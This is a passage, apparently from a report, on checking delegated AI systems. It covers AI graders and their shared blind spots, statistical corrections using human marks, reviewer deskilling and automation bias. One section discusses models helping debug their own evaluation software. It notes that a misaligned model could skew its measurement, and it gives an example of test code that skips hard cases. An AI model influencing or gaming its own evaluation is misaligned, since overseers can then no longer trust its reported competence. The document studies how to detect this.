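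Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to update a system's impact assessment at set times and when the system's function or scope changes. A new model version that does the same job might not obviously count as such a change, even though it could alter thousands of decisions.

Airline pilots must pass scheduled reviews and also have enough recent flying experience. In the United States, an airline captain must pass a proficiency check every year and, every six months, either pass another or complete an approved simulator course. Pilots must also have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot who falls short cannot serve on that type until they requalify.

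Simulator tests are the most useful part of pilot reviews to copy for AI, because they cover emergencies that a pilot may never meet in ordinary flying. A review of an AI system should include written cases of rare disasters. The six-month interval is harder to apply to AI, because a supplier can replace a model overnight, while a pilot's skills fade gradually.

### Giving a review the power to withdraw authority

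A common objection to frequent reviews is that they become routine paperwork. Staff who have found nothing wrong three times in a row will be tempted to copy the previous report and change the date, which leaves the organisation with many reviews but very little evidence of whether the system is still competent.

The bank's figures show when this objection holds. A careful review every 89 days that catches 90% of faults costs about $497 a day, including the losses from undetected changes. The bank would spend almost the same on reviewing if it halved the budget for each review and held one every 45 days, but if the hurried reviewers caught only 40% of faults, the total cost would rise to about $672 a day. The quicker reviews are worthwhile only if they catch at least 58% of faults.

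An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch defects by planting some. It might give them ten altered versions of the system, each with a known defect, mixed in with sound ones. If they find eight, their detection rate is probably between 44% and 97%. That range is wide, but the test would at least expose reviewers who had stopped looking.

The better answer to the objection is to give reviewers the power to change something. Under SR 11-7, a model's validators needed explicit authority to challenge its developers and users, and had to report to someone with enough influence to get faults corrected. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If the faults were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model. The Federal Reserve kept part of this in 2026, when it described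 effective challenge as the work of people with the expertise, independence and standing "to effect any change".

SR 11-7 suggested checking whether validation has influence by looking for cases where it had led a bank to change a model or its use. This is a sensible check, provided no one turns it into a quota, because a good system may pass several reviews in a row without needing changes. But if an organisation has held 40 reviews of a dozen systems and never restricted one, someone should ask what a reviewer would have to find for the organisation to restrict a system.

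The OCC applies the same reasoning to people who oversee AI systems day to day. As National Law Review puts it, an approval that amounts to little more than clicking a button will not necessarily be meaningful. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt the system's actions. Capacity is easy to overlook, but if the retailer has dismissed its customer-service team, no reviewer can realistically withdraw the refund model, even if the rules allow it. The organisation therefore needs some staff who can take the work back and a contract that lets it restrict or stop the supplier's system.

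If a delegation continues until someone ends it, a manager can extend the system's authority simply by postponing the review. A fixed expiry date prevents this, because the authority ends on that date unless someone renews it. Utah's agreement with Doctronic had a 12-month limit of this kind.

When the delegation expires, it can fall back to the first stage, with a person approving each decision. Switching the system off could leave a thousand customers a day without a decision. The extra work of approving decisions gives the organisation a strong reason to finish the review.

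## Using AI systems to grade AI systems

Monthly audits and full reviews both need someone to mark decisions right or wrong. A staff member who takes six minutes to check a refund claim would need 1,000 hours to check a month's 10,000 decisions. An AI grader, a model that marks another model's output, could check them all in a day at far lower cost.

Human marks have other drawbacks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI graders, points out that people disagree, so their marks are hard to reproduce when evaluation has to run continuously. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human evaluators to assess language models on executive decisions, found that adding newer models gets harder because the original experts are no longer available.

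However, a grader can only report the mistakes it notices, and it is likely to miss the ones it would have made itself.

### How an AI grader works

The organisation writes a rubric, a list of what makes a decision right. For refunds, it might include whether the order is less than thirty days old, whether the order record supports the stated reason, and whether the model referred any mention of an injury to staff. The grader's prompt contains this rubric, the claim, the records and the refund model's decision. The grader returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, usually with a reason.

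*Agent-as-a-Judge* writes this as ŷ = J(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the output to be graded, *C* is everything else the grader receives and ŷ is the verdict. The choice of *C* greatly affects which mistakes the grader can catch. A grader given only what the refund model had may misread the same ambiguous date. If *C* also includes the courier's proof of delivery, which arrived a week later, the grader can catch mistakes that the refund model could not have avoided. Some newer graders also run explicit checks before reaching a verdict.

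*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, distinguishes scoring one answer from choosing the better of two. A retailer assessing a refund model needs single-answer scores, because its pass mark is a failure rate and the better of two models may still be poor. But these scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the grader changes. A retailer that upgrades its grader should therefore have the new one re-mark some old decisions before comparing this month's failure rate with last month's.

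AI graders have several known biases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists preferences for longer outputs, certain styles and keywords, and outputs from the grader's own model family. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds sensitivity to the wording of the prompt and to the order in which answers appear. An organisation can cancel the effect of order by running each comparison in both orders, but it can't correct for a bias it doesn't know about. The institute concludes that evaluators must check a grader's reliability on the specific task before they rely on it.

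To check the refund grader, staff mark a random sample of decisions without seeing its verdicts. The retailer then works out the grader's catch rate (the share of wrong decisions it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of right decisions it flags). Suppose staff mark 200 decisions and find 20 wrong, and the grader flagged 16 of those 20. Its catch rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94% because it is based on only the 20 wrong decisions.

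### Errors that the grader shares with the system

Suppose the refund model gets 10% of its decisions wrong. The table shows what three graders would report about 10,000 decisions if none of them raised any false alarms.

| Grader | Wrong decisions flagged | Reported failure rate | Agreement with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of failures | 800 | 8% | 98% |
| Shares the model's blind spots and catches 30% | 300 | 3% | 93% |
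| Passes everything | 0 | 0% | 90% |

If the pass mark were 5%, the second grader would approve a model that fails twice as often as allowed. Its 93% agreement with the truth would probably reassure a manager, but a grader that passed everything would reach 90%. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that if a grader agrees with the truth on a share *r* of cases, its reported rate can still be wrong by up to 1 − *r*. A supplier that quotes only an agreement rate therefore omits the catch rate, which matters most.

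An organisation that knows the catch rate *c* and the false-alarm rate *a* can correct the grader's report:

true failure rate = (reported rate − *a*) / (*c* − *a*)

For the first grader, this gives 8% / 80% = 10%, which is right. But the catch rate depends on both the grader and the model it grades. Suppose the retailer measured 80% on its old refund model, then switched to a new one that shares the grader's blind spots. The grader now reports 3%, so the formula gives 3.75%, but the true rate is still 10%. The retailer has to measure the catch rate again whenever either model changes.

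According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, most evaluators skip this step and either treat the grader's marks as the truth or apply rules of thumb, such as averaging over several prompts. The paper's method builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and lets them differ between groups of cases. That would suit a retailer whose grader marks cases about damaged goods well but cases about late deliveries badly.

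Ranking systems by a weak grader's marks can put them in the wrong order. Suppose a grader marks 100 yes-or-no decisions by comparing them with its own answers, 80 of which are right. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and System B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The grader counts those extra correct answers as mistakes, so it scores A at 95% and B at 90%, even though B is better. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when every system is right on all the cases the grader gets right. Real systems only come close to meeting this condition, but when Llama 3 70B, which has 79% accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, graded the ten best models on that test, their ranking was still badly out of order.

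### Graders favour models like themselves

Researchers first noticed the problem in models that graded their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models used as graders recognize their own outputs and favor them. Public leaderboards responded by leaving the grading model out of the ranking, which assumes that it grades other models neutrally.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested that assumption. They needed a measure of how similar two models are that doesn't simply reward both for being accurate. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of yes-or-no questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. The researchers' measure, CAPA, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

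CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two models matched on 91% of questions, their CAPA would be 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. On multiple-choice questions, CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave to each option.

The researchers took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard test that covers 14 subjects, and gave each one to 39 models in multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how accurate each model was and how similar it was to each of nine graders. The graders then marked the free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge, without an answer key.

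All nine graders gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects accuracy, because the more accurate models were also more similar to the graders. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained statistically significant. The adjusted correlations were 0.60 or more for the five smaller graders and 0.45 or less for the four larger ones, so using a more capable grader seems to reduce the bias but not remove it.

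A buyer who relied on Qwen2.5-72B as a grader would have picked the worse of two models. The grader marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Shared mistakes could explain why the graders favour some answers, even without a preference for familiar prose. If both models have learned the same wrong answer, the grader will mark it right. This explanation fits these graders because they worked from memory. The effect may be smaller for a refund grader with the returns policy and the order record in its prompt, because it has less need to guess. The models are also about two years old.

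### Shared mistakes across companies

Choosing a grader from a different company is the obvious precaution, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports it. The paper measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If two models guessed independently among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. The paper finds that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when the models share a developer or base architecture.

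The correlation is also substantially higher for models that are individually accurate. Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. The two best models on the market may therefore share more blind spots than two mediocre ones, even if rival companies built them.

Some of this overlap may come from the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct and more accurate models may be drawn to them. This matters for explaining why models converge, but not for a retailer, whose grader will miss the error either way.

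Limited evidence from 2026 suggests that newer graders still have the faults found in older ones. *EuroExec* used one frontier model as a grader and reproduced the biases reported in earlier literature on the first attempt. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) studied graders for self-improving agents, but every agent and grader came from one model family, so it could not distinguish the faults of AI graders in general from those of that family. Human experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the paper's agreement figures measure how well one model agrees with another.

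An organisation can easily make the same compromise. Staff mark a few dozen cases, someone adjusts a model until its marks match theirs, and the model's marks then become the reference answers for the remaining cases. A grader checked against those answers looks accurate even where it repeats the model's mistakes.

A panel of graders is a popular remedy, but its value also depends on how many errors the graders share. Suppose each of three graders misses 20% of failures and the majority decides. If their misses are independent, the panel misses about 10%. Now suppose all three graders miss the same 15% of failures, and each independently misses another 5%. The panel then misses about 16%, which is hardly better than a single grader's 20% and takes three times as much grading.

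Unanimous approval is even more misleading. If 10% of decisions are wrong and the graders never raise false alarms, a decision that all three pass has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being wrong when the graders are independent, and about a 1 in 60 chance when they share the blind spot.

The retailer should therefore choose its graders by testing them on known failures of its own refund model and checking which failures each one misses. A slightly weaker grader that catches failures the others miss can add more to a panel than another strong grader.

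### Correcting a grader with human marks

A grader with unknown faults can still be useful if people also mark a random sample of the cases it grades. The organisation then adds the grader's average error on that sample to the rate estimated from the grader's marks, as in the monitoring method of Zhang and colleagues. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

This simple correction can be less precise than the human marks alone, because a poor grader adds noise. Dorner and colleagues describe a refinement that gives the grader a weight *λ*:

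estimated failure rate = staff's rate + *λ* × (grader's rate on the unmarked cases − grader's rate on the marked cases)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the grader's marks. The best *λ* depends on the correlation between the grader's marks and the true ones. It equals that correlation if both sets of marks have the same failure rate and there are plenty of cases with only the grader's marks.

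Suppose staff mark 200 random refund decisions and find 20 wrong, or 10%. The grader flags 22 of the same 200, or 11%, and 10% of the other 9,800. It found slightly more to object to in the staff's sample than elsewhere, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more than its share of bad decisions. The estimate should therefore come down a little. With a correlation of 0.6, it becomes

10% + 0.6 × (10% − 11%) = 9.4%

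The gain in precision depends on the correlation *ρ*. With the best weight and ample unmarked cases, the estimate is as precise as one based on 1 / (1 − *ρ*²) times as many human marks alone. At a correlation of 0.6, that factor is 1 / 0.64, or about 1.56, so 200 human marks give the precision of about 310. With the simple correction, they would give the precision of only about 250.

The standard error of the retailer's estimate falls from about 2.1 percentage points to about 1.7. That is a welcome gain for almost no extra labour, but far from enough to replace the staff. The same 200 marks would give the precision of about 1,050 marks at a correlation of 0.9, but only 220 at 0.3.

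### Why a weaker grader can at best halve the work

The grader's marks tend to correlate poorly with the truth when the system is newer and better than any available grader, which is when help is most needed. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of correcting its marks can reduce the number of human marks needed by more than half. A test that needed 1,000 human marks without a grader would still need at least 500 with one.

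The theorem makes several assumptions:

- Every decision is either right or wrong, and the grader either passes or fails it.
- People mark a random sample of the cases, while the grader can mark as many as anyone likes.
- The method has to give the right answer on average, whatever the grader's faults.
- The grader's marks are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the system's decisions are.

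The first step of the proof shows that no such method can beat the weighted formula. Dorner and colleagues derive this from the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. A human mark is therefore never worth more than 1 / (1 − *ρ*²). The second step shows that *ρ*² cannot exceed one half.

Suppose the system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and the grader judges at most 900 of them correctly. The grader then makes at least 100 mistakes, each of which is a missed failure or a false alarm. If it catches 70 of the system's 100 failures, it misses 30, so it must also raise at least 70 false alarms. In general, it raises at least one false alarm for every failure it catches, so at least half of its flags are false.

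The most informative grader within this limit catches all 100 failures and raises 100 false alarms. This leaves no uncertainty about the 800 cases it passes, which are all correct, but each of the 200 cases it flags is as likely to be right as wrong.

Statisticians measure the uncertainty about a right-or-wrong mark by its variance, *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a failure. Without the grader, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With it, the variance is 0.25 for a fifth of the cases and zero for the rest, which averages 0.05. The grader therefore removes 44% of the variance, and this share is *ρ*². Each human mark is then as informative as 1 / 0.56, or 1.8, marks without the grader.

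By the same argument, for any failure rate *x*, the variance falls from *x*(1 − *x*) to *x*/2, which is always more than half the original. As failures become rarer, the value of one human mark approaches that of two used without an AI grader, but never reaches it.

Real graders did worse than this ideal. Dorner and colleagues had flagship models of the time grade other models on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of how well models follow instructions. The largest possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when they graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often well below two, even when the grader was somewhat better than the model it graded. The gains were larger when the grader gave probabilities instead of a pass or fail, but they stayed below two for frontier models.

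### What escapes the limit

Dorner and colleagues show that the limit rises in proportion when the grader is more accurate at marking than the system is at deciding. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the system could make each human mark worth up to four. In the earlier monitoring example, the grader made 200 audits worth more than 900 because it was wrong about 1% of decisions, while the refund model was wrong about 5%.

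A grader can be that accurate if marking is much easier than deciding. Checking that a refund went to the right account is easier than judging whether a customer is telling the truth. Better information can also make a grader that accurate, which is the best reason to give it the courier's records. An organisation with thousands of old human marks could also train a specialised grader on them. A retailer that delegates to a small, cheap model can have a stronger one grade it, although the evidence on shared errors is a reason to check how much that helps.

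Another way around the theorem is to choose which cases people mark, because the theorem assumes a random sample. In the example with 200 flagged cases, marking only those would make each human mark as useful as nine marks on random cases. But this works only because the grader in the example passes no failures. A grader that shares a blind spot with the system it grades would pass some, and the organisation can't rule this out unless people keep marking some of the cases the grader passes.

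An organisation can also use outside knowledge, such as a firm lower limit on the grader's catch rate. The estimate then needs fewer human marks, but it is wrong if the limit is wrong.

The theorem concerns only how precisely an organisation can estimate the average failure rate. A grader that flags all 100 wrong decisions along with 100 correct ones is of limited use for that estimate, but staff who read only those 200 decisions would find and correct every wrong one with a fifth of the reading needed to check them all.

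### When a model vouches for itself

Checking an AI grader against human marks works because the marks come from a source independent of the grader. Without them, an organisation may end up using a model to establish that the same model is reliable. The philosopher William Alston called this kind of reasoning epistemic circularity. His main example was sense perception, which people trust partly because it has usually turned out to be right, even though they relied on their senses to find that out.

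Alston thought a belief could be justified despite circularity. If eyesight is reliable, people may be justified in relying on it. But the same circular argument can be made for an unreliable source. A fortune-teller could ask a crystal ball whether crystal balls are accurate and get a favourable answer.

A grader's assessment of its own work can expose a fault, but approval is almost no evidence that the grader is good. Suppose a good grader would approve its own work 99% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Someone who initially thinks the grader is equally likely to be good or bad should raise the probability that it is good to only 52% if it approves its own work, and lower it to 9% if it rejects it.

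In September 2026, Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined internal records, including Slack messages, and put 26% of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February.

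Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Claude could understate its own part in the work, or overstate it, for example if a researcher settled the difficult questions in a conversation that left no record.

A constant tendency to exaggerate cannot explain the rise, because it would have inflated the February figure too. A change in the records, the rating model or the instructions could explain some of it. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of 200 pieces of work without seeing Claude's ratings. The people's ratings would show the share at AL4 to within about six percentage points, and whether Claude's ratings are too high or too low.

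METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides outside evidence on the related question of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work. The research organisation's staff had about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed employees, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help was a large part of the reason. This is consistent with a rising index, but it doesn't verify the ratings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning.

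The second disclosure, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, is that staff used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The card warns that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, could influence the software meant to measure it. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk because it thinks its current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals of that kind, and it found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.

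*When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic admits the circularity without resolving it. The objection is fair when applied to the second reason, because some of the tests that found no such goals may have run on software the model had helped repair. The first reason does not depend on those tests, but it is a judgement about training, not a measurement.

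A model can distort an assessment of competence without having hidden goals. Suppose it fixes a crash in the test software by skipping any case that takes too long. If those are the hardest cases, the score rises. People can catch this mistake by reading the change, but Anthropic warns that teams may accept code they don't fully understand when they are short of time.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a similar concern about a later model. The model's evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The essay claims that the system card states some verdicts more confidently than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

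The Opus 4.6 card also reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. Outside tests like these reduce the circularity most when the testers use their own software and graders. A retailer that used a model to help write its test scripts can do a similar check on a small scale. Staff can take 50 cases from the original records, mark them by hand and compare their failure count with the scripts'. They should include any cases that the scripts skipped.

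## Human reviewers who depend on the system or its developer

Marking cases by hand is a good check on an AI system only if the reviewers are independent of it. They may have lost the skill to judge the task, or may have seen the system's answer before giving their own. Their employer may also have too much at stake to accept a failing result. All three kinds of dependence tend to make a weak system look better than it is, but they need different remedies.

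### Losing the skill to judge

People keep a skill by practising it, and they get less practice when they delegate the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts without writing any. The lawyer may stop noticing when a draft leaves out something important. The article concludes that a more capable system can weaken oversight because people delegate more work to it.

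The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. The centres introduced it in late 2021, and from then on it was on for some days and off for others. The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

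| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

When the doctors worked without the software, their detection rate was 6.0 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

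The table also shows how dependence can distort a comparator. Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the software raises detection by about three points. But detection with the software looks worse than the doctors' earlier unaided rate, shown in the first row. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such software in this way, because the doctors in the control group were also using it on other patients. An organisation should therefore measure its staff's performance before it introduces a system and keep the result for later comparison.

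The study was observational, and something other than loss of skill may explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas. Either explanation would fit the lower detection rate with the software on, although that difference could be due to chance. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per examination barely changed.

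Two other studies found no loss of skill. In Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. But the confidence interval for the change extends to a final rate of about 23%, so the study can't rule out a loss of five points. The software had not improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much.

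The two studies also tested different situations, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is a closer comparison with the Polish one because half of the hospital's examination rooms had the software and half did not. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline over three years, but the doctors may have improved through ordinary experience in that time, which could have hidden a loss.

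A randomised experiment with a much simpler task supports the idea that AI help can weaken unaided work. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 for the first 12 and lost it without warning for the last three, while the other group worked alone throughout. The people who had used AI did worse on the last three problems and were more likely to skip them. But the other group had just practised on 12 problems, so the difference reflects one missed practice session and perhaps lower effort. It does not show that experts with decades of experience forget how to do their jobs.

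van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, object that losing a skill isn't necessarily harmful. They call the change "skill reallocation". A doctor who leaves the spotting of growths to software may pay more attention to examining the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. They compare this to the way people adapted to calculators and autopilots. In their reply, three of the Polish study's authors called their own work hypothesis-generating.

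The objection holds for many skills. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* accepts that some skills will narrow or pass to specialists, and that a physician doesn't need to calculate every risk score by hand. But the physician still has to know enough to notice a score that makes no clinical sense.

Assessing a system can require people who are able to do its task without it. A laboratory can tell whether a growth that a doctor removed was an adenoma, but it never receives the adenomas that nobody saw. Someone who can find adenomas without the software has to look for those. A retailer can let its staff forget how to judge whether a parcel arrived if the courier's records settle the question. An organisation can safely let a skill go when it has another reliable source of right answers and won't need people to take the work back. Otherwise, some people have to keep practising. Van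 de Sande and colleagues accept this too, and recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it.

### Keeping a panel in practice

An organisation can maintain the skill in a small panel without asking everyone to practise. The retailer might have five members of staff each decide 20 claims a week without the refund model. At six minutes a claim, this takes ten hours a week. If software picks the claims at random, the retailer also gets about 430 independent judgements a month to compare with the model's decisions. If a second person checks a sample of the staff's decisions, the retailer can also see how often staff currently make mistakes.

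The five members of a panel can share a habit that the rest of the profession would reject, just as the home-care agency's reference answers reflected one scheduler's preferences. Rotating the members helps, but each new member needs enough regular practice to stay competent.

Unaided practice is harder to justify when it leads to worse results for the people affected. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in American veterans' hospitals. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% in hospitals that received detection software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% in the others. The network performs about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If it reserved 5% of them, or 12,000, for unaided practice, doctors would find adenomas in roughly 500 to 600 fewer patients. Many of the missed adenomas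 might never have become dangerous, but a hospital would need a good reason to accept missing them.

Recorded examinations avoid the problem because nobody's care depends on the result. They also measure skill better. A hospital would need about 820 live examinations before the change and 820 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. One doctor does far fewer than that in a few months. Recordings that contain known adenomas can give every doctor the same difficult cases. They test camera handling less well, so a hospital might combine them with some live examinations in which the doctor looks unaided first and then switches the software on for a second look. This takes longer but doesn't deprive the patient of the software.

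### Seeing the system's answer first

Even a skilled reviewer can judge poorly after seeing the system's answer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that people read medical images far less accurately when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The World Economic Forum's article cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information they needed to catch the fault was available.

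*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of the same effect with ChatGPT-4o. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All the doctors had training in the use of AI and were free to ignore its advice. One group received error-free recommendations, while the other received some with deliberate errors. The first group's diagnostic score averaged 84.9%, about 14 percentage points higher than the second group's.

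Both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have done better without AI. Some of the gap may be due to the correct advice helping the first group. But if the doctors had judged every case independently, the quality of the advice would not have affected their scores, so training and the freedom to disagree were evidently not enough to make them independent.

This matters because many organisations measure a system's competence by how often reviewers agree with it. Suppose the refund model gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer working alone misjudges 5% of claims. The table compares a reviewer who decides before seeing the model's decision with one who sees it first and gives way in two-thirds of the cases where they would have disagreed.

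| Per 1,000 decisions | Reviewer decides first | Reviewer sees the model's decision first |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions the reviewer disputes | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer disputes | 95 | 32 |
| Agreement with the model | 86% | 95% |

The model and the reviewer are the same in both columns, but the second figure would meet the 95% agreement that Nolla Health's pilot in Utah requires. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate could be too high for the same reason. The reviewer who gives way raises 30 fewer mistaken objections but misses 63 more of the model's errors. Storing the model's original decision reveals the errors that reviewers corrected, which masking would hide, but not the errors they left uncorrected because of automation bias.

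### Errors that pass into the next test

The reviewer's mistakes can distort later assessments of the model if the organisation uses the reviewed decisions as reference answers. In the second column, the reviewer accepts 68 of the model's errors and wrongly overturns 15 of its correct decisions, so 83 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong. Measured against these answers, the model appears to fail only 4.7% of the time.

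Suppose the retailer tests a better model that gets only 30 of the same claims wrong. If none of those 30 are among the 83 claims with wrong reference answers, the model's answers differ from the reference answers on 113 claims, for an apparent failure rate of 11.3%. The retailer would keep the old model, which in fact fails more than three times as often. A weak AI grader can cause the same reversal, but people are less likely to suspect a reversal when the reference answers carry a staff member's name.

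Organisations therefore need to record how each reference answer was produced. If the person who gave it had already seen an AI system's answer, the retailer should have someone else judge the case before using the case in a test. Doing this for every old case may be too expensive, so the retailer could start with a random sample to find out how often the new judgements differ from the old ones.

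### Blind marking and planted errors

In blind marking, the reviewer records a decision before seeing the system's. This is the most direct remedy for automation bias, and it also provides reference answers that the system's decision hasn't influenced. The order must be compulsory, so the software should show the system's decision only after saving the reviewer's. The reviewer can then change their mind, but the first decision stays on record.

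Blind reviewers need the original documents. A reviewer who reads only the same model's summary of a customer's messages is still relying on the model, and may never learn that the customer mentioned an injury.

The main drawback of blind judgements is that reading a claim from scratch takes longer than glancing at a decision. At six minutes each, 200 blind judgements take 20 hours. That is reasonable for a monthly audit, but judging every claim this way would bring back the work the retailer wanted to save by delegating the decisions.

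An organisation can also measure how much seeing the model's decision sways its reviewers by showing them the decision on a random half of the sample, hiding it on the other half, and comparing the two agreement rates. With 200 claims in each half, a gap as large as the one between 86% and 95% would probably be too big to attribute to chance. If there is no clear gap, the organisation has some reason to trust agreement figures from ordinary reviews, although a sample of that size could miss a small effect.

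An organisation can test the reviewers, rather than the system, by planting decisions it knows to be wrong in the normal queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test X-ray screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to the pictures of real bags.

Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong refusals and staff catch 35, or 70%. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 55% to 82%. If the same staff found 21 genuine wrong refusals among that month's reviewed claims, the true number was probably about 30 (21 / 0.7). The range is 26 to 38 if the catch rate is the only source of uncertainty.

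This correction assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but they are often easier because people tend to invent obvious mistakes. Real errors from past audits, with the names and dates changed, are a better choice, though they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Planting too many errors will also overstate reviewers' usual performance, because reviewers who normally see one error in a hundred claims will become more alert if they suddenly see ten.

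When an organisation plants errors to test its reviewers, the software must block every planted decision before it takes effect, or a customer could lose a refund because of a test. Staff should know that the organisation plants errors, even if they don't know which ones, because secret tests can make people feel their employer is trying to catch them out. A manager who punishes every miss may teach staff to reject anything slightly unusual, so the organisation also needs to measure the false-alarm rate.

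### When the assessor depends on the developer

A skilled, unbiased reviewer may still have to work with what the developer provides. A developer that writes the test can leave out the cases its system handles badly, perhaps without meaning to. Even the independent test of Epic's sepsis model left out some early cases on Epic's recommendation.

Assessors can depend on the developer for access too. If they need its permission to see internal records, they have a reason to avoid annoying it. The developer may also control what the public learns, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

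Regulators can depend on developers for expertise. According to the World Economic Forum's article, the European Union's AI Office must get much of its knowledge from the organisations it regulates. The article attributes this to a gap in competence rather than a conspiracy.

Fees are the most familiar problem. An assessor that earns $20,000 from each quarterly review would lose $80,000 a year if a failing result ended its contract. It can favor the developer without lying, by accepting a generous definition of an error or by giving the developer another chance to fix a fault before the official test.

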